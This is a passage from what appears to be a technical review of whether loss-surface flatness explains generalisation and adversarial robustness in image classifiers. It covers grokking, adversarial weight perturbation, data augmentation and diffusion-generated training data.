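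Han and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to flatness in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025). They compared relative flatness and neural collapse as explanations for the late generalisation in grokking. In neural collapse, the features of all images in a class shrink towards a single point. By regularising each property separately, they found that neural collapse goes with high training accuracy but does not reliably track generalisation. They describe relative flatness as potentially necessary for generalisation.

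Han and colleagues' work is closer to an intervention on flatness than anything in adversarial training, but the claim that flatness is necessary for good generalisation is weaker than the claim about error. Flatness could be necessary and still be useless for choosing between two fairly flat networks. Han and colleagues also say it is unclear how closely the grokking they induced artificially resembles ordinary grokking. Their flatness term may also have changed more than flatness, because Opazo showed that it can push two networks with identical predictions in different directions.

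In adversarial training, at least three explanations other than flatness fit the results. AWP and strong S2O penalties slow the fitting of training images, which could by itself prevent robust overfitting. AWP also makes the weights in the deeper layers smaller, according to Wu, Xia and Wang. Weight changes may also lead a network to learn features that are harder to attack. An experiment could test the first explanation by stopping plain adversarial training and AWP at the same robust training error and comparing their test errors.

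Like the learning rate, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ are training settings. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* found that in ordinary training, sharpness correlates more strongly with such settings than with generalisation. A setting that lowers sharpness can improve generalisation in one set-up and worsen it in another.

### Augmentation and generated data

Training on extra or altered images makes models at least as robust as AWP does, even though it isn't designed to flatten the loss surface. This suggests that flatness isn't the main cause of robustness, but the evidence is limited because such training usually flattens the surface too.

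Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that flatness is how data augmentation works. Their condition is that the altered images fill a small ball of radius $r$ around each original. If the network has a low loss throughout these balls, it must also have a low loss for small weight changes, because each small weight change has the same effect on the output as some small change to the image. The guaranteed radius in weight space is

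$$r\cdot\min_x\frac{\sigma_{\min}^{x}}{\sigma_{\max}^{w}},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}^{x}$ is the smallest factor by which the output responds to the image and $\sigma_{\max}^{w}$ the largest factor by which it responds to the weights.

In their experiments, augmentations that produce many images close to the original tended to improve robustness consistently across corruptions, attacks and changes of domain, while those that produce almost none rarely did. On CIFAR-100, AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of an image, produces many such images, and methods that change the image's style produce almost none.

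The theory is less convincing as an explanation of adversarial robustness. Robustness requires the output to respond less to the image, but this shrinks the guaranteed radius. The theorem on flatness also compares only the sharpest solutions with and without augmentation, and it allows them to be equally sharp, so it does not show that the network training finds will be flatter.

Data augmentation has a mixed record against robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that cutting patches out of images or blending pairs of images does not beat early stopping, and Wu, Xia and Wang confirmed this. Stutz and colleagues found that models trained with AutoAugment were about as robust at the end of training as models trained with AWP, but fitted the training images even less closely.

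Generated images have a larger effect. In the published CIFAR-10 results that Jin and colleagues list, a wide residual network trained with TRADES and no extra images reaches 53.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding AWP raises this to 56.2%. A slightly smaller network trained with a million extra images generated by a diffusion model reaches 61.0%, though not all of the difference comes from the data, because the training recipes also differ in other ways. Jin and colleagues trained that network for five more epochs with S2O and got 61.4%, but they list no result for the same extra training without the S2O penalty.

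Robust accuracy has since risen to about 70% in the strongest of the public models that *Auto-ART* selected. It is hard to judge from leaderboards whether robust overfitting persists at this level, because they score a single set of weights per model, which does not show whether robustness was already falling when training stopped.

More data could improve generalisation without any change in flatness. In the quadratic calculation for held-out gradients, using twenty times as many images cuts the excess loss by a factor of twenty at the same curvature, because the training minimum moves closer to the held-out one. The calculation is only a rough guide for deep networks, but it shows that a flatter surface could accompany better generalisation without causing it.

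AWP also seems to help less when data are plentiful. For a network trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, Wu, Xia and Wang found a gain of only 0.5 points under AutoAttack, compared with 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three methods without extra data. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, AWP lowered the robust accuracy of such a network from 61.14% to 60.55% under the attack on score differences. Networks pre-trained on other images were an exception, gaining 2.5 points. The general pattern makes sense if AWP works mainly by preventing overfitting, because extra data already reduce overfitting.
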